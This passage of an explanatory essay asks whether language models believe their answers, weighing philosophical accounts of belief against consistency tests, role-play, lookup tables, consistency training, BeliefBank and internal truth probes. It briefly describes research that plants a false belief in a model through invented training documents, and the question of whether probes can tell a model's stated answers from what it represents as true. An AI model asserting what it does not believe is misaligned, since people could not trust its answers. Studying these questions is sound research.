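How much these differences matter depends on the account of belief. For Dennett, and for Elga and Rayo, the Hawthorne model has the stronger claim to belief because two of its failures follow a pattern. For Schwitzgebel, the other model may be closer to believing, since it can answer from either direction and reject the negation, and its only failing is that its answers are somewhat unsteady. A representationalist would ask whether a single record produces each model's right answers.

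They also disagree about the Hawthorne model on its own, and different findings would change their verdicts:

| Account | Does the Hawthorne model believe it? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes, if its other answers make sense | Confusion about people and music in general |
| Dennett | Yes, if the belief helps to predict its answers | A simpler rule that predicts them equally well |
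| Cherniak | Not yet clear | How it responds to its own conflicting answers |
| Schwitzgebel | In between | The right answer to the negated question in a full sentence |
| Fodor | Probably | No internal record behind the right answers |
| Elga and Rayo | Probably, with limited access | Failure on most questions that people would expect a believer to answer |
| Hofweber and colleagues | Yes, but irrationally, because it also believes the negation | Evidence that it isn't trained to be truthful |

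None of these findings is a higher or lower score on the tests the model has already taken. A minimum score could still be useful for a limited purpose, such as choosing which of several models to rely on for facts about composers, as long as they all take the same test.

Checking how a model corrects itself may be the most informative addition to the test, because it can distinguish models with identical scores. The Hawthorne model and the other model both scored 79%. In a new conversation, the tester shows the Hawthorne model both of its "yes" answers, and it withdraws the one to the negated question. When she asks it to choose between its two titles, it keeps *Abyssal Melodies* regardless of their order. The other model defends whichever of its four titles she shows it first, so only the Hawthorne model has a settled view of what Hawthorne composed.

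## Consistent answers without belief

Consistent answers are not enough to show that a model believes them. A model might pass every test described so far, with answers that agree across paraphrases, negated questions and reversed questions and that a single latent belief predicts, because it is keeping up a fiction, looking its answers up in a table, or was trained with rewards for agreement. A separate program might also be removing its contradictions before anyone sees them.

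### A story that holds together

A user asks a model to play a teacher in a novel in which Sally Ride was the first woman in space. A model that plays the part well will name Ride however the question is worded, deny that Valentina Tereshkova was first, and add that the first woman in space was American. These answers are consistent because they all follow the novel's story. The model may still believe that Tereshkova was first, and may even use that belief to avoid mentioning her flight, so its consistency is not evidence that it believes what it says about Ride.

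A tester can change the model's role and see which answers stay the same. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trains a model on about 20,000 invented documents that support a false belief, then asks 16 questions that the model would answer differently if it held that belief. The paper repeats the questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that can give a model a role. This method is less useful for the polite assistant role that developers train chatbots to play, because no prompt is certain to turn that role off.

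### Asserting and believing

Asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. An actor who says "It is raining" on stage isn't asserting that it is raining, so nobody takes her to believe it. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to assert "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, but the speaker denies having the belief that she presents herself as having when she asserts the first half. Moore's paradox isn't a logical contradiction, so a model that said Tereshkova was first, and also said that it didn't believe so, would pass a test that looked only for contradictions.

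Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 understand what is wrong with such sentences. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each. One added "but that's okay", one added "but I don't believe that", as in Moore's examples, and one contradicted the claim. The models judged whether a fictional speaker who sincerely said each sentence made sense. All of them accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's kind less often and the contradiction least often, except Haiku when it reasoned first. People rank the sentences in the same order.

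In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible. The table shows how much more often the models accepted a sentence in the classroom than when Robin asserted it.

| Sentence | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's kind, first half read aloud | +53 points | +40 points |
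| Harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models were evidently responding to the difference between reading and asserting, and not just to the classroom.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these verdicts by reasoning about Robin's beliefs. In separate prompts, they asked what Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and which of those situations she might be in if she said the odd sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks so dangerous that she believes it isn't. Seven of the 12 models answered that she would not then say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when told that she had said it, the same seven answered that she might well be in that situation. The models' written reasoning suggests that many of the verdicts drew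 on the paradox or a rule about assertion instead. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, and when the prompt gave no context, 70% of the texts across all models went straight from a rule about assertion or the paradox to "no".

The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The experiment also concerns Robin's assertions, so it can't show whether the models believe their own. It does suggest that adding questions like "Do you believe that?" to a consistency test wouldn't make the test sufficient to show belief, because a model that has learned the rule can consistently assert both "p" and "I believe that p" without believing p.

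### A table of answers

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. Such a machine is easy to build for a fixed test. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts on 1,500 cases would need only 24,000 entries, and a careful programmer could make them all agree. Any belief behind that consistency would be the programmer's, because no entry in the machine depends on any other. If someone changed "Tereshkova" to "Ride" in the entry for the reversed question, all the other entries would stay the same.

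No table could store every conversation that a tester might improvise. If she can choose among 1,000 questions at each of 20 turns, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, and the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So a system that answers improvised questions consistently can't be looking up whole conversations.

A model can still resemble a lookup table for some facts. For example, after researchers repair the reversal curse, the model may store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. A tester could correct one direction by further training and check whether the other changes too.

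### Training a model to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues tried to make BERT more consistent by giving it further training on paraphrases. The training program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers under two wordings, and adjusts the weights to bring them closer together. If an answer has probability P under one wording and Q under the other, the penalty is

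disagreement = sum over all answers of (P − Q) × ln(P / Q)

The table shows what this gives for two wordings of a question about which network first showed *Homeland*. The right answer is Showtime.

| Probabilities in one wording | Probabilities in the other | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Showtime 70%, NBC 30% | Showtime 40%, NBC 60% | 0.38 |
| Showtime 90%, NBC 10% | Showtime 90%, NBC 10% | 0 |
| Showtime 10%, NBC 90% | Showtime 10%, NBC 90% | 0 |

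The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the last row does as well as the one above it. A model could also reduce the penalty to zero by answering "NBC" for every programme. To prevent this, Elazar and colleagues kept training BERT on its ordinary task of filling in blanks, which rewards it for matching real text.

The trained model was also more consistent on relations left out of the extra training, so it had learned more than a list of matching pairs, but it was still not fully consistent. *From Drift to Coherence* describes a more recent method that fine-tunes a model so its probabilities drift less when it answers the same question repeatedly. The paper reports more coherent answers with no loss of accuracy.

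Training a model to answer consistently weakens the test as evidence of belief, because a model trained to give the same answer to paraphrased questions will probably do so whether or not it believes the answer. A tester should therefore use relations that the training didn't cover, such as negation if the model was trained only on paraphrases. Such training doesn't rule out belief, since children whose teachers train them to avoid contradictions still believe things.

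A model's ability also makes its consistency scores hard to interpret, because a model that knows the answers will look consistent for that reason alone. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable to check whether a model's belief stays the same as the text in its context window grows.

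Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics improved belief consistency, but models with this training also made more logical errors. The researchers take this as a sign that belief consistency and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together. If so, a tester who counted only logical errors could rank models' belief consistency in the wrong order.

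It is less clear that they measured belief. If every option is acceptable, the model has no reason to think that the one it picked is true and the others false. Sticking to its choice may be more like a novelist remembering that the heroine has a brother than like someone believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### BeliefBank, a program that repairs contradictions

Kassner and colleagues left their model, Macaw, exactly as it was and built a second program around it. Macaw answers yes/no questions about animals and plants and gives a confidence for each answer. The outer program, BeliefBank, has 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Each rule has a weight. BeliefBank works on the questions in batches:

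1. It stores each of Macaw's answers as a sentence, marked true or false, with Macaw's confidence as its strength.
2. A constraint solver looks for the set of true/false marks with the lowest total penalty. Overruling one of Macaw's answers costs that answer's confidence (after rescaling), and breaking a rule costs the rule's weight.
3. When a new question arrives, the program can add three stored beliefs to the prompt. It can choose them at random from those about the same animal or plant, or prefer those that a wrong answer would contradict. For "Is a poodle an animal?", good choices are that a poodle is a dog and that a poodle is a mammal.

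Suppose Macaw says that a swallow is a bird, with a confidence of 0.9, and that it is a fish, with a confidence of 0.6. BeliefBank expresses "nothing is both" as two rules, one in each direction, with a weight of 1 each. Ignoring the rescaling, the solver has four options:

| What the solver accepts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Bird and fish | 1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| Bird only | 0.6 |
| Fish only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |

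It therefore marks "a swallow is a fish" as false. If the two confidences had been swapped, it would have marked a swallow as a fish and not a bird, and the result would have been just as consistent.

Kassner and colleagues report that BeliefBank's answers were both more consistent and more accurate than Macaw's. The gain in consistency is expected because they measured it with the same rules that the solver enforces. The gain in accuracy is more interesting, but the rules came from ConceptNet and WordNet, two databases of general knowledge and word meanings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what the makers of those databases knew about animals, rather than from information that Macaw already contained but did not use in its answers.

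### Whose belief it is

Macaw answered that a swallow is a fish, and BeliefBank now records that it isn't. Kassner and colleagues attribute the corrected belief to the "overall system", of which Macaw is one component. This seems right when only the solver is running, because Macaw never receives the corrections and would still answer that a swallow is a fish if BeliefBank were disconnected.

The third step makes the case less clear, because BeliefBank then adds stored beliefs to Macaw's prompt before Macaw answers. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. But Otto decides what to write down and has come to rely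 on the notebook in his daily life. Macaw is more like one of BeliefBank's sources, since it doesn't control which answers the solver overrules or which ones appear in its prompt.

But BeliefBank still needs that source. The solver replaces each sentence with a number, so it would work the same way if sentence 12 were gibberish. Only Macaw and the people who supplied the rules connect the stored records with swallows. So if anything here believes that a swallow isn't a fish, it is the combined system.

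*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) deals with the same kind of mistake in the model itself. It uses further training to suppress false beliefs, such as that swallows are fish, so that the model reasons from true ones. Any corrected belief then belongs to the model, because the correction doesn't depend on an outer program that could be disconnected.

### Four conditions on what happens inside

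Since different mechanisms can produce the same consistent answers, Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network. They want to know whether it marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. Researchers search for such marks by using probes on the network's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

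| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs |
| Coherence | Paraphrases get the same mark and negations the opposite one, and the marks extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers, people and other subjects |
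| Use | The model relies on the marks when it produces its output |

Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence alone is too weak a test of belief. Suppose a novel about Sally Ride settles every question. A network that marked sentences by whether they are true *in the novel* would be perfectly coherent, because each sentence is either true or false in the novel, not both. The same applies to "true at world w", one of their own examples, where w can be any possible way for things to be. Only one of those worlds is real, and coherence isn't enough to identify it. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues built a probe that searched mainly for coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that its results were fragile.

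Accuracy alone is also too weak a test. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on statements they knew to be true or false, and it was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if it had been trained on other negated sentences. The probe had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

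To test for use, researchers change the representation and see how the model responds. If they switch the mark on "Paris is in France" from true to false, and the model then calls the sentence false, it was probably relying on the mark. Requiring use wouldn't exclude the role-player, because "true in the novel" could guide all its answers. Requiring accuracy would exclude it, since the novel is wrong about Ride, but could also exclude a sincere believer who was wrong about nearly everything. Herrmann and Levinstein accept the accuracy requirement as a practical starting point because researchers can check for true beliefs more easily than for merely reasonable ones.

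Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions. They used probes on individual attention heads and on the residual stream, the running record that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the condition of use, since shifting their internal states along the direction the probes had found reliably changed their behavior. With training on varied data, the direction for truth was consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. The models did least well on coherence, which was only moderate and is too weak a condition to establish belief by itself.

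Mendozza and Søgaard find the results for single attention heads especially encouraging, and say that these results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by what it does, regardless of what it is made of. A philosopher who thinks belief requires more than this could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

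### Whether real belief would add anything

One reply to all these worries is that they ask for too much. If a system gave consistent answers on every subject and acted on them, it would bet on what it said was likely, plan around it, and change its plans when it learned that it was wrong. It is hard to see what difference *real* belief would make to such a system. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an earlier piece by Herrmann and Levinstein, begins with a joke on this theme by the writer Scott Alexander. One angel is impressed by what human chemists have realized, and another replies that they haven't truly realized it and are only manipulating abstractions mechanically.

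Dennett accepts the reply because, as an interpretationist, he thinks being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. The reply also fits the tradition in decision theory that infers people's beliefs from their preferences. In that tradition, someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely, whatever goes on in her head. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation. They look for one because, when they wrote in 2024, models did little except produce text, so there was much less behaviour to infer beliefs from than there is with people.

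Davidson is also an interpretationist, but he would not accept the reply as it stands. In 1987, he imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to create an exact copy of him, which goes home and talks to his friends just as he would. He denied that the copy had any thoughts, because it had never learned its words from the things they stand for. Schwitzgebel could accept the reply only if the system also had the feelings that go with belief, such as surprise. Fodor and other representationalists reject it because they think a belief must be an internal representation that plays the right part in producing behaviour. Block rejects it because his table would behave perfectly with no thinking behind its replies.

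The reply is more persuasive for the other cases in this section. A model that is only playing the teacher should stop naming Ride once the novel is over and something depends on the right answer. If it kept treating Ride as the right answer in everything it said and did, we would have little reason to still call this a role. Likewise, if training for agreement or an outer program made all of a system's answers and actions consistent, an interpretationist could say that this was how the system came to have beliefs.

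However, the reply depends on the word "all". Even a test with thousands of questions covers only a small part of what a system might say, and most consistency tests don't look at what it does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* also tests what models do, by having them choose between two options and comparing the feature they say mattered most with the one that drove the choice. A role-player could pass that test too, if its character always chose for the reasons it gave. So someone who agrees with Dennett about perfect consistency can still doubt that a model believes its answers, even if it has passed every test it has been given.
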